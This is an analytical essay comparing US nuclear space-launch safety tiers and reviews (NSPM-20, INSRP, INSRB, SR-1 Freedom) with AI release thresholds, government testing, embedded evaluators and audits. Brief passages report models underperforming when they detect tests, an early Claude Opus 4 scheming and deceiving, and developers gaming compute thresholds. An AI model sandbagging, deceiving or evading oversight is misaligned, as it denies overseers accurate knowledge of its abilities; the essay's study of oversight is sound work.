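The launch rules use numerical limits partly to decide how closely officials must examine a mission and who may approve it. An uncertain estimate does less harm in that role than it would if officials used it to decide whether to launch. If the estimate is too high, the mission gets more review than it needs, and if it is too low, the mission still gets a safety analysis and a simpler review, so someone may notice the mistake. Governments and AI developers also sort models before release, using tests of hacking ability, the amount of training computation, or capability levels that developers define themselves.

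### The safety guidelines

NSPM-20, the White House memorandum of 2019, has three numerical guidelines for the dose that an accident could give to any member of the public. (A millirem is a thousandth of a rem.)

| Dose | Its probability should not exceed | Lowest dose in the band × probability |
|---|---|---|
| 25 millirem to 5 rem | 1 in 100 | 0.25 millirem |
| 5 to 25 rem | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 millirem |
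| More than 25 rem | 1 in 100,000 | 0.25 millirem |

The memorandum gives no reason for the numbers, but the last column suggests they were chosen to keep the expected dose about the same under each guideline. The permitted probability is roughly inversely proportional to the dose.

The guideline for the smallest doses is lenient. Mars 2020 had about a 1 in 80 chance of an accident of any kind, so it would have come close to meeting the 1 in 100 guideline even if every accident had exposed somebody. The other two guidelines are much more demanding. None of the three depends on how many people an accident would expose, so a launch that endangers one person can get the same result as one that endangers ten thousand. NSPM-20 partly makes up for this by requiring the mission's safety report to estimate how many people might receive more than 5 rem.

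These are guidelines rather than strict limits. Planners "should, as appropriate, seek to ensure" that a mission meets them. NASA's *Nuclear Flight Safety* (2022), the agency's rulebook for applying NSPM-20, requires any departure from the memorandum to be referred to the head of NASA, who must report it to the White House science office.

### The three tiers

NSPM-20 sorts launches into tiers by the amount of radioactive material on board, the calculated risk and the type of reactor fuel. It measures that amount in multiples of the A2 value, which international transport rules set for each radioactive material. A launch that meets any one condition for a tier belongs in that tier or a higher one.

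| Tier | Cargo | Calculated risk | Reactor fuel | Who approves a government launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 100,000 × A2 | Below the levels for Tiers II and III | No reactor | Head of the sponsoring agency |
| II | More than 100,000 × A2 | At least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a dose of 5 to 25 rem | Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | Head of the sponsoring agency, after interagency review |
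| III | Any amount | At least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a dose above 25 rem | Any other nuclear fuel | The president or, for civilian missions, the director of the White House science office, after interagency review |

NASA starts Tier I at 1,000 times A2 and has simpler checks for smaller amounts.

A launch can meet the guidelines and still need White House approval. The guidelines allow up to a 1 in 100,000 chance of a dose above 25 rem, but Tier III, which requires that approval, starts at 1 in 1,000,000. A mission with a 1 in 300,000 chance of giving somebody such a dose is well within the guideline but still falls in Tier III.

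The gap provides a margin for error. A launch could exceed the 25-rem guideline and still avoid Tier III on calculated risk only if the estimate were more than ten times too low. For doses of 5 to 25 rem, the gap is a factor of 100. Both margins are useful, but the tenfold one isn't large, given the 53-fold revision for Mars 2020.

### Sorting a Mars rover

Perseverance's generator held about 59,000 curies of plutonium. One curie is 0.037 terabecquerels (TBq), the unit that the transport rules use, and the A2 value of plutonium-238 is 0.001 TBq. The size of the cargo is therefore

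$$\frac{59{,}000\times 0.037\ \text{TBq}}{0.001\ \text{TBq}}\approx 2{,}200{,}000\ \text{times A2}$$

This is 22 times the 100,000 limit, so a launch carrying the generator is in Tier II before anyone has calculated the chance of an accident. Two of the generator's 32 fuel pellets would exceed the limit.

A cargo of small heaters usually stays below the threshold. World Nuclear News' *NASA, DOE join forces for 'new era' of space technologies* (2026) reports that the United States plans to supply 24 plutonium heaters for a European Mars rover. Each heater of this type holds about 2.7 grams of plutonium dioxide, or 33 curies, so 24 of them come to about 29,000 times A2. NASA once considered a solar-powered rover with 80 heaters, which would have come to about 98,000 times A2.

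The A2 value partly reflects how dangerous a material is. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen far less harmful than plutonium, has an A2 value of 40 TBq, so a curie of plutonium-238 counts as much as 40,000 curies of tritium. The measure does not reflect how well the designers have protected the cargo or how reliable the rocket is. A mission planner can calculate it years before launch, and an outsider can check it.

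The calculated risk is harder to determine. The 2019 assessment of Mars 2020 put the chance of a dose above 25 rem at about 1 in 990,000, just over the Tier III threshold. If that estimate had determined the tier, lowering it by 2 percent would have moved the mission down to Tier II, even though the upper end of the estimate's uncertainty interval was 1 in 270,000. The 2014 assessment would probably have put the same mission in Tier II. An agency that wanted to avoid the White House would have a motive to look for a small reduction, and with so many uncertain inputs it could probably find one. Interagency reviewers also examine Tier II analyses, so they could notice the adjustment.

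NASA decides the tier up to three times, because a new estimate can change it. It bases a preliminary decision mostly on the cargo and the fuel, before it commits to the final design and construction. It also fixes the A2 values it will use then, since the international rules change from time to time. It makes a provisional decision about halfway between the first and final versions of the safety analysis, so that a change of tier is not a surprise. The final decision follows the completed analysis or, in the higher tiers, the interagency review. For the cargo, NASA uses the largest amount it expects at any stage when an accident could affect Earth.

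### Reactor fuel and SR-1 Freedom

A reactor needs its own rule because the transport rules set no A2 limit for unused uranium enriched to 20 percent or less. (Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction most easily.) A launch carrying a large new reactor would count as carrying almost nothing if measured by A2 alone.

Under NSPM-20, a reactor that runs on uranium enriched to less than 20 percent goes in Tier II, and one that runs on any other nuclear fuel goes in Tier III. The stricter rule is based on the risk of nuclear proliferation, since a country or group that obtained highly enriched uranium could use it in a bomb. Even a very safe reactor with such fuel would need White House approval. The rule also gives designers a reason to choose fuel that is less useful for weapons.

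SR-1 Freedom, NASA's reactor-powered Mars mission, will use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), enriched to between 5 and 20 percent. In July 2026, the Department of Energy announced a conditional commitment to supply it (*Energy Department to Distribute Third Round of HALEU to NASA and Radiant*). The fuel therefore puts SR-1 in Tier II. Reactors automatically go in at least that tier, as the American Institute of Physics noted when NSPM-20 came out. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, or a successor would approve the launch after an interagency review.

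The Journal of Space Commerce's *Space Reactor-1 Freedom* (2026) instead predicts that the mission will need presidential approval in Tier III, but gives no basis for this. It could be right if the safety analysis finds at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a dose above 25 rem. Such a finding seems less likely than for a plutonium generator. The reactor will start 48 hours into the flight, after the spacecraft has escaped Earth's gravity, according to World Nuclear News, so a failed launch would drop only fresh fuel. But the analysts will have to consider whether a crash could start a chain reaction, which could give a person close to the wreck a large dose. This could happen if the reactor fell into water, for example, because water slows neutrons and can make a chain reaction easier to sustain.

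The fuel rule puts a reactor that starts up far from Earth and one that runs in low orbit in the same tier, Tier II, if they use the same fuel. The one in low orbit is more dangerous because it could fall back to Earth with its intensely radioactive fission products, as Kosmos 954 did. Only the safety analysis, which has to cover operation as well as launch, would move it to a higher tier.

The timetable is tight whichever tier applies. NASA wants the full safety analysis 12 months before a Tier II or III launch, the interagency evaluation 9 months before, and the request for approval 7 months before. For a launch in December 2028, those dates are December 2027, March 2028 and May 2028. NASA announced the mission in March 2026, which leaves 21 months for the safety analysis. Reviews under the old procedure generally took four to seven years.

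### Reusing an earlier analysis

Under NSPM-20, an agency that flies the same generator or reactor several times can prepare a safety report for the nuclear system itself. The report establishes a safety basis envelope, the set of conditions within which the analysis and safety measures give assurance that the system is safe. A later mission's own report can rely on this work if the mission stays inside the envelope. Otherwise, the agency has to analyse the differences.

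Suppose an envelope covers fires up to a certain temperature and duration, and impacts up to a certain speed. A new mission puts the same generator on a rocket without solid-fuel boosters, so any fire would probably stay within the envelope. But if the new spacecraft is heavier and could land on top of the generator with more force, the agency would need to analyze the impact again, though not the fire.

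The earlier analysis may also be wrong. If NASA had never revisited the 2014 findings on how well Perseverance's generator would survive an impact, a similar mission could have stayed inside the envelope while relying on the same mistake. NSPM-20 tells agencies to review their system reports every year. Before a project manager reuses an analysis, NASA also requires them to find out what gaps earlier reviewers identified and what analysts have learned since.

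The White House encouraged this kind of reuse in NSTM-3, its April 2026 memorandum on space reactors. Besides asking agencies to accept one another's safety analyses, it suggested using one analysis of a nuclear system for several missions and one environmental assessment for similar activities. NASA and the Defense Department are to run parallel reactor programmes. The White House also told NASA to favour designs whose reactor hardware and fuel can be used both on the Moon and in space, which would make a common analysis more practical.

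Isaacman, quoted in SpacePolicyOnline's *White House Releases Space Nuclear Initiative*, said the United States had spent more than $20 billion on dozens of space nuclear projects and flown only one reactor. Launch review explains little of that record. The nuclear rocket programme NERVA, for example, ended when enthusiasm for space exploration faded after Apollo. Still, repeating the same analysis for every flight of the same reactor would be a poor use of scarce specialists' time.

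The drawback of sharing an analysis is that any mistake in it would affect several missions. If one agency accepts another's analysis without examining it, it also loses a chance to find the mistake. A sensible compromise would be to spend some of the money saved on a better review of the shared analysis.

### The classified cyber test

The closest US government equivalent of a launch tier for AI is the "covered frontier model". *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it. A model that reaches the threshold is a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Developers of covered models may then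 choose to give the government early access.

An article on the legal news site Mondaq traces the order to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

A test of ability measures danger more directly than a model's size does, but this one covers only hacking. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon would fall below the threshold. The test could also miss a model that was good at hacking if the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, or if the model detected signs of a test and performed below its ability.

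The test can also produce false alarms, because safeguards may stop most users from using the released version for attacks, and criminals may already have a similar model. Officials could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold as such models spread, but they would then stop reviewing models that are just as dangerous as those they once reviewed.

Keeping the test secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the questions, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible, as anyone can with the A2 calculation. A developer that submitted several versions could still work out roughly where the threshold lay and stop just below it. It could avoid designation more easily by not taking part, because the order makes the whole arrangement voluntary, whereas a space agency cannot opt out of the tier system.

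### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's frontier AI law of 2025 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later training such as fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", although the developer can contest this and the European Commission can designate models trained with less compute. Neither threshold triggers a launch-style approval. According to the law firm Pillsbury, US states such as California and New York have imposed duties covering governance, transparency and incident reporting.

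A common rule of thumb gives the compute for the main stage of training:

$$\text{operations}\approx 6\times\text{weights}\times\text{tokens}$$

Tokens are the pieces of words that a model learns from. The 6 arises because training takes about six operations per weight for each token. A model with 100 billion weights and 30 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. With 500 billion weights and 40 trillion tokens, the total is about 1.2 × 10²⁶, enough to exceed both. (Many models use only some of their weights for each token, and then the formula counts only those.)

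A developer can estimate this figure before training begins, so it is available early, like the A2 multiple. But the A2 multiple is weighted for danger and this figure is not, so an operation spent learning to translate poetry counts the same as one spent learning to break into a bank.

Compute thresholds miss a growing number of dangerous models over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less training compute. For example, if the necessary compute halved every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in one year would take 10²⁵ a little over three years later. A model can also solve harder problems by working longer on each one, which adds no training compute. A specialised model, such as one trained on biological data, can be dangerous in its own field at a fraction of the size of a general model. False alarms are common too, because a developer can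 use a lot of compute to train a mediocre model.

The simplest way to game the threshold is to stop training just below it. A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one, which transfers much of the ability with little additional compute. This keeps the small model under the threshold unless the rules also count the compute used for the large one. Lying about compute is harder, at least for the biggest training runs, because they need data centres and chips that show up in contracts and electricity bills.

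### Developers' own capability levels

Several developers have set their own capability thresholds. OpenAI's April 2025 framework had a "High" level for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier and a "Critical" level for models that could open up new ones. Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels" serve a similar purpose. These schemes can cover dangers that the government's cyber test leaves out, such as help with biological weapons or a model's ability to speed up AI research.

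The levels are mostly defined in words, so a developer has to judge which test results amount to reaching one. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the level for helping people make chemical or biological weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, even though they might prove unnecessary.

Another developer might resolve the same doubt the other way, particularly if a competitor was about to release a similar model. The developer writes the levels, chooses and runs the tests, and interprets the results, and it can change the levels later. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another company released a high-risk model without comparable ones. A reasonable argument for this is that one company's caution achieves less when a model with the same risks is already available elsewhere. But if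 several developers have such a clause, the least careful one can set the standard for all of them.

An agency sponsoring a launch also has an interest in the result and prepares its own safety analysis, but it did not write the thresholds and cannot change them on its own.

### Where to put the threshold

The gap between the launch guidelines and the tier thresholds is worth copying. Suppose officials would worry about any model that can solve at least half of all tasks of a certain kind, and they test models on 200 such tasks. Even if the tasks are a fair and independent sample, the score of a model that can solve exactly half of them will vary by chance. The 95 percent margin is

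$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{200}}\approx 0.07$$

or 7 percentage points either way. A review threshold at 50 percent would miss this model about half the time. At 43 percent it would miss only about 1 in 40, but it would also flag about half of the models whose true rate is 43 percent.

Failure to bring out the model's full ability in testing is probably a bigger problem than chance. If the testers brought out only four-fifths of that ability, the model would score about 40 percent and often fall below even the lower threshold for review, and adding more tasks would not fix that.

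How low to set the threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error. Say a review costs a developer $20 million in delay and would prevent half of the incidents that cause $10 billion in damage. It is then worth doing whenever the chance of such an incident is more than

$$\frac{\$20\text{ million}}{0.5\times\$10\text{ billion}}=0.4\%$$

These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate the chance of an incident well, but they show why a trigger for review can reasonably be much more sensitive than a rule for refusing release. The supply of reviewers limits this argument, because if a low threshold sends them ten times as many models, each model may get too little attention.

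Compute and ability tests are most useful at different stages, much as NASA starts with the cargo and later uses the calculated risk. Compute can show early on which models to prepare for, and once a model exists, tests can raise or lower its level of review. NASA also counts the largest cargo, and the AI equivalent is to test a model with the best tools and the longest working time that any user is likely to give it.

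### When a model is updated

Developers update their models much more often than NASA redesigns a generator. The June 2026 order has no rule for whether a new version of a covered model is also covered, or whether an updated model needs another test if its earlier version fell below the threshold. Fully reviewing every small change would be wasteful, but a little further training can remove safeguards or improve a specialised skill without adding much compute.

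Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full new assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one fully assessed, or when six months of improvements had accumulated. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods.

Such a rule has to compare the new model with the last one that got a full review. Suppose each update adds 30 percent to effective compute. After six updates, effective compute is 1.3⁶, or about 4.8, times that of the reviewed model, so the fourfold rule would require a new assessment. If the developer compared each version only with the one before, the rule would never apply. An AI developer can split a large advance into small updates with almost no extra effort. A launch sponsor could hardly do the same, because it would have to split Perseverance's plutonium between 22 rockets to stay within the Tier I cargo limit.

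A safety basis envelope for a model would have to include more than its weights. It might specify the tools the model can use, how long it can work unsupervised, which safeguards are on and who has access. Giving an unchanged model control of a web browser or publishing its weights could take it outside the envelope. New knowledge should also reopen the analysis, as the cybersecurity incidents of 2026 did for Anthropic's alignment rating.

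The comparison with a generator is weakest when a model's weights change. Engineers who thicken a generator's graphite wall can usually say which of the old impact tests still apply. But further training can alter behaviour the developer didn't mean to change, and nobody can yet identify those changes by inspecting the weights. A developer could reasonably reuse its list of hazards and its analysis of account controls for the new version, but it would need to repeat the tests of the model's capabilities and behaviour.

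## Independent review of the safety analysis

The sponsor of a nuclear launch writes its own safety analysis and usually wants the launch to go ahead, so people from other agencies check the analysis for the more hazardous launches. Until 2019, these reviewers did many of their own calculations. The board that replaced them does very few, which should save money but may mean that it misses more mistakes. Some AI developers now accept outside reviewers too, largely on terms the developers choose.

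### How the old panels worked

Under the 1977 directive, each Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel (INSRP) had three coordinators, one from each member agency. For the Galileo mission, they came from NASA's headquarters safety office, the Air Force's inspection and safety centre, and the Energy Department's office for environment, safety and health, according to *Literature Review* (Shockley, 2023), a history of launch reviews written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC, which regulates civilian reactors on the ground, sent an observer. The Environmental Protection Agency became a fourth coordinator in 1995.

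Five subpanels did most of the technical work. They covered launch accidents, reentry, the power system, weather, and effects on health and the environment. These topics roughly follow the order of the risk calculation. *The Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel's Galileo safety evaluation report* describes the subpanel members as independent experts from the national technical community. According to Shockley, membership lists given to Congress in 1986 show that most worked for some branch of the three agencies, though often in safety offices or research groups.

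The panel saw the sponsor's Safety Analysis Report in preliminary, updated and final versions. Its members also attended the sponsor's meetings, and NASA and the Energy Department gave them extra test data. This let them comment on a design while the engineers could still change it.

For Galileo, the panel used a NASA simulation code to calculate its own source terms. The largest release in such a simulation tends to grow with the number of runs, because more runs turn up rarer accidents. The panel left out events of negligible probability so that its maximum would not depend on the number of runs, but this meant it had to judge which of the worst accidents to count. The Mars 2020 analysts instead reported the 99th percentile, which does not grow this way. The health subpanel for Galileo also did its own dose calculations, which covered contaminated vegetables and seafood.

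The panel put its findings in a Safety Evaluation Report, which described the possible accidents, their probabilities and their consequences, and compared the mission's risk with other risks. The report did not recommend for or against the launch or discuss the mission's benefits. Gray, Huff and colleagues, who coordinated the review of Ulysses, spent more than a year on independent analysis before writing their report.

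Each mission had a new panel, but some people worked on more than one review. Gray and Huff also worked on the Galileo review and, with three others, wrote *Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel* (Joyce, Gray and colleagues, 1989), the volume that records the Galileo coordinators' decisions. One of the three was L. J. Ullian, apparently the range safety officer whose count of rocket failures Feynman used after the Challenger accident.

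### What the reviewers changed

The panels' clearest effect on hardware came in 1968, when an interagency panel reviewed the plutonium generator for the Apollo landings. It found that an unplanned reentry of the lunar module could disperse the fuel. According to Shockley, the panel proposed that the designers contain the fuel instead of letting it burn up. Two years later, the contained fuel apparently survived Apollo 13's reentry. The panel probably does not deserve all the credit, because the designers of the Nimbus generators had already moved towards keeping the fuel intact.

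The Galileo review is one of the better documented because its Safety Evaluation Report is public. The panel disagreed with NASA about the boosters and also changed the sponsor's analysis. The second volume of the report records those changes. The reviewers mostly changed the estimate, and NASA still launched.

The government approved every mission that an INSRP reviewed. This is weak evidence that the reviews were a formality, because a panel that gets a design changed early removes a reason to refuse the launch later. But the record contains no example of a panel's findings stopping a mission that its sponsor wanted to fly, so nobody knows what would have happened in such a case.

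### The case for a cheaper review

For Cassini and later missions, the whole process, including the environmental statement and the sponsor's own safety analysis, took between four and eight years and averaged six and a half, according to figures that Shockley cites. Cassini took the longest, with almost eight years between the formation of its panel and the final Safety Analysis Report. The White House's figures were four to seven years and at least $40 million per review.

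The reformers thought much of this effort was wasted. An official told Ambrose that analysts sometimes spent it on distinctions "in a range that is not really significant". Ambrose also reports that the cost and complexity of the reviews had largely confined nuclear power to NASA's most expensive missions, although a plutonium shortage also contributed.

A rough calculation supports the reformers. The 2019 assessment of Mars 2020 expected 493 cancer deaths per million launches. US agencies value preventing one death at very roughly $13 million when they weigh up regulations, so the expected cost of those deaths was

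$$\frac{493}{1{,}000{,}000}\times \$13\text{ million}\approx \$6{,}400$$

The estimated chance of a release was 1 in 960. Even if a release cost $1 billion to clean up, the expected cleanup cost would be only about $1 million. If the estimate was even roughly right, a $40 million review could not pay for itself by making the launch safer.

A review is worth far more if the estimate may be badly wrong, as NASA's was for the Shuttle. Also, the estimate for Mars 2020 was low partly because earlier reviewers had pushed designers to contain the fuel. So the calculation supports cutting reviews of familiar generators on familiar rockets more strongly than it supports cutting reviews of new designs.

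It is also unclear how much time the reviewers added. Shockley reports that the slowest document was typically the Energy Department's safety analysis, which the sponsor needs under any system. Much of the work also took place while engineers were building the spacecraft, so the six-and-a-half-year process did not add that much delay. One specialist predicted in 2021 that the new rules would save time and money for missions with small plutonium heaters but very little for those with full-size generators.

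### The standing board

Seven agencies have members on the Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board (INSRB): NASA, the NRC, the Environmental Protection Agency, and the Energy, Defense, Transportation and State Departments. A smaller group drawn from the board conducts each mission's review.

The White House told the board to get involved once a mission has a conceptual design, so that planners have time to fix any gaps without delaying the launch. Before the sponsor finishes its analysis, the board must tell the head of the sponsoring agency what is missing. The board then judges the quality of the finished report. It may recommend more analysis, but it "is not tasked with repeating or conducting its own analysis".

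The board has interpreted this as allowing a little analysis. Its guidance, the Playbook, says reviewers may do a calculation if it focuses on a particular area and takes little effort, and gives 20 hours as an example limit. The board prefers calculations that test how sensitive the sponsor's results are to its assumptions. Reviewers are to sample the main parts of the safety analysis first, then examine the most important risks more closely.

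A reviewer with 20 hours could still catch some serious mistakes. Comparing NASA's booster failure estimate of 1 in 100,000 with a table of past rocket failures would take an afternoon if the table already existed. Recalculating Galileo's source terms would take far longer. The board can ask the sponsor to redo such work, which is partly how the Mars 2020 models improved, but it will usually have to rely on the sponsor's answer alone.

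The main loss is therefore the second estimate. Shockley cites a 1991 paper by Sholtis and colleagues that credited the subpanels with deeper and more independent analysis. A second calculation, especially one that uses different data, can expose a mistake that nobody would notice by reading the first. It is less useful if the reviewers use the sponsor's code, as the Galileo panel partly did.

The Playbook also excludes sabotage and theft, as well as a sponsor's safety management unless it bears directly on a hazard in the analysis. Excluding safety management looks risky. Before the Challenger accident, NASA's managers treated eroded seals as proof of a safety margin, and reviewers who don't examine management are less likely to notice that kind of reasoning.

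### How independent the board is

Helton, Garman and colleagues write in *Overview of the Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board Playbook* that NASA set up the board and handles its administration but does not run it. The board has no chair, and NASA has the same standing as the other members.

The sponsoring agency supplies the chair of each group that reviews an individual mission. After the group issues its Safety Evaluation Report, the chair can speak for the whole group on urgent matters before the launch. The head of the sponsoring agency and the NASA administrator must also agree on the terms of each review, including its cost.

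When NASA sponsors a mission, its administrator could encourage a lenient review in several ways. For SR-1 Freedom, the reactor-powered mission to Mars, NASA would provide the review board's chair, and the administrator (or the administrator's delegates) would be on both sides of the agreement about the review's terms. The board can only advise, and if the mission stays in Tier II, the administrator would decide whether to launch.

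Other rules work against this. Agencies are supposed to appoint people from offices without a stake in the mission, and reviewers must declare conflicts of interest. The NRC, the Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department don't sponsor launches, and the Transportation Department licenses private ones. The board's charter calls for consensus. If members cannot agree, they prepare a minority report, which goes to both the sponsor and the White House science office. A NASA administrator could still overrule a dissenting reviewer, but could not easily hide the dissent from the White House.

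The sponsor can also restrict who takes part in a review when national security requires it, after consulting the president's national security adviser. Some military missions may need this restriction, but it lets the agency under review help decide who sees its analysis, and that agency might exclude the members that have no launches of their own.

Outsiders often cannot check how well this works. The safety reports and evaluations for Mars 2020 and its predecessor are not public, although a 1992 United Nations resolution calls for countries to publish safety assessments before launch. The board is also new, and had not yet taken a mission through the full process when Helton and colleagues described it. No INSRP ever reviewed a reactor, so SR-1's reviewers will have no earlier panel's report on one to consult. This makes it harder to justify going without a second calculation for that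 mission.

### Government testers of AI models

The nearest AI equivalents of the board are two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department. Taxpayers fund both, so neither depends on a developer's fees. Government testers can also use secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that private testers lack.

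They still need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI listed both institutes among its outside testers, along with private groups such as METR and Apollo Research. It said outside assessors of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final candidates for launch. In a separate account of its external testing, OpenAI says these evaluations supplement its own.

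A draft of the June 2026 U.S. executive order proposed giving the government 90 days of access to a model before its release, but the signed order cut this to 30, according to PPC Land. Under NASA's schedule, the INSRB gets about 90 days with a finished safety analysis, after following the mission for years. A model's testers may first see it only a few weeks before the public does.

Developers publish summaries of some of the results, and the institutes publish some reports of their own, such as the UK institute's December finding that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 often suspected it was being tested. Neither institute can block a release on its own authority. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, an April 2026 issue of the newsletter Transformer, criticizes government testing.

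A government tester may have mixed motives too. The Commerce Department exists largely to help American business. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear technology and judged its safety. Congress split the Commission in 1974 for that reason, giving regulation to the NRC and development to another agency.

### Private reviewers and the right to publish

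METR's 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a reviewer can take no money from a company and still depend on it. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for such assessments, although developers give it access to their models and free use of them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model, a version without the usual restrictions, and the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published (METR, 2026).

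METR has also tested Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. Anyone can do this once a developer publishes the weights, but that is too late to affect the release.

OpenAI went further on 16 November 2026, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that people from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan to spend six weeks on site assessing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

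Six people working for four months have nearly 4,000 working hours, and can spend much of that time on their own investigation. In this respect, they are closer to the old INSRP than to the INSRB with its 20-hour calculations. The INSRP seems the better model for AI, because AI developers have no standard method of analysis whose quality a reviewer could check.

The rules on publication are more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms Apollo Research agreed to. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but cannot ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells its assessors unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors establish it independently. Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something and how this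 limits its conclusions.

That last right is important because readers will at least know that something is missing, which they would not if the company could edit a report silently. It resembles the INSRB's minority report, with the advantage that the public can see it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that outside evaluators would get the same access as employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it does not keep this promise, and researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said it fell far short of what the company had offered. The limits on access are easy to defend where they protect trade secrets or security, but less so where they stop an assessor from following up something unexpected, since unexpected problems are a main reason to have assessors on site.

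The first assessments also focus on training and on OpenAI's own use of its models. They may influence later releases, but the programme doesn't require any release to wait for their findings.

### The auditors due by 31 December

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of protection:

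- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord set no dates, but in early December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for the controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

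This order is slightly odd, because the auditors will arrive a month before the minimum standards they might be expected to audit against. This could help if the companies let the auditors comment on the standards, as the INSRB comments on an unfinished safety analysis. Otherwise, the auditors may check whether a company follows rules it wrote for itself.

Auditing a company's controls is also different from judging whether its model is safe. Suppose a company's rules require it to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. An auditor could confirm that the company ran every test, recorded the results and told the right people, but a dangerous model could still have passed if the test was too easy. A useful audit would also have to assess the quality of the test, which would take specialist knowledge.

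The companies will choose their auditors and normally pay them. The main problem is that a company can replace an auditor who finds too many faults, and auditors who want more work will know this. A launch sponsor also pays for its INSRB review, but it cannot switch to a more lenient board. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the accord's arrangements a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would profit from stricter rules.

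Finding reviewers whom everyone trusts may be difficult. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some existing evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members worry about AI risk. A conventional audit firm would avoid that complaint but might know less about AI. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) adds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The launch reviewers had an easier task in this respect because the plutonium generators changed little from one mission to the next.

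| Reviewer | Who pays | Access and time | What the public sees | Power to stop a launch or release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSRP, until 2019 | The agencies | Draft analyses and test data; over a year for Ulysses | Some reports, such as Galileo's | None |
| INSRB | The sponsoring agency | Involved from the concept stage; about three months with NASA's finished analysis | NSPM-20 does not require publication | None |
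| US and UK institutes | Taxpayers | Early and final versions of some models; up to 30 days under the US order | Developers' summaries and some reports | None of their own |
| METR, for GPT-5.6 Sol | METR takes no fee | Final model, a less restricted version and raw reasoning | A post that OpenAI approved | None |
| Auditors under the accord | Normally the company | OpenAI's assessors get from six weeks to four months on site | Reports go to a board committee; OpenAI's assessors may also publish | None in the accord |

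### A model that changed after an outside test

An outside reviewer without a veto can still affect what a developer releases. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against using it, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published this advice in its report on the model that May. The version Anthropic released had gone through further training.

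The test's contribution is uncertain. Anthropic attributed much of the behaviour to the early version's tendency to follow harmful instructions. It had worked to reduce that tendency, and might have done so without outside advice. The same doubt applies to the panel that reviewed the Apollo generator.

In both cases the reviewers saw an early design, when their advice was still fairly easy to follow. A tester who first sees a model 30 days before its release can reasonably ask for a better filter or a short delay, but it is much harder to ask the developer to retrain the model, particularly if the company has already announced a date.

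## Who gives the final approval

The launch reviewers can only advise. For more than forty years the final decision belonged to the president, who normally left it to the director of the White House science office, and there is no record of a refusal. Since 2019, the head of the agency sponsoring the mission can approve all but the most hazardous launches. AI developers decide when to release their own models, but in June 2026 the US government made one company withdraw two models.

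### From announcing launches to approving them

The White House first became involved for diplomatic reasons. In May 1961, before the first launch of a plutonium generator, President Kennedy's national security adviser told NASA that the president wanted to make the first official announcement of every nuclear launch. *Launch Approval Processes for the Space Nuclear Power and Propulsion Enterprise* (Buenconsejo, Lal and colleagues, 2019) notes that under this arrangement the president announced launches but did not decide whether they went ahead. The study was written for the White House science office and drew on interviews with nearly 60 specialists.

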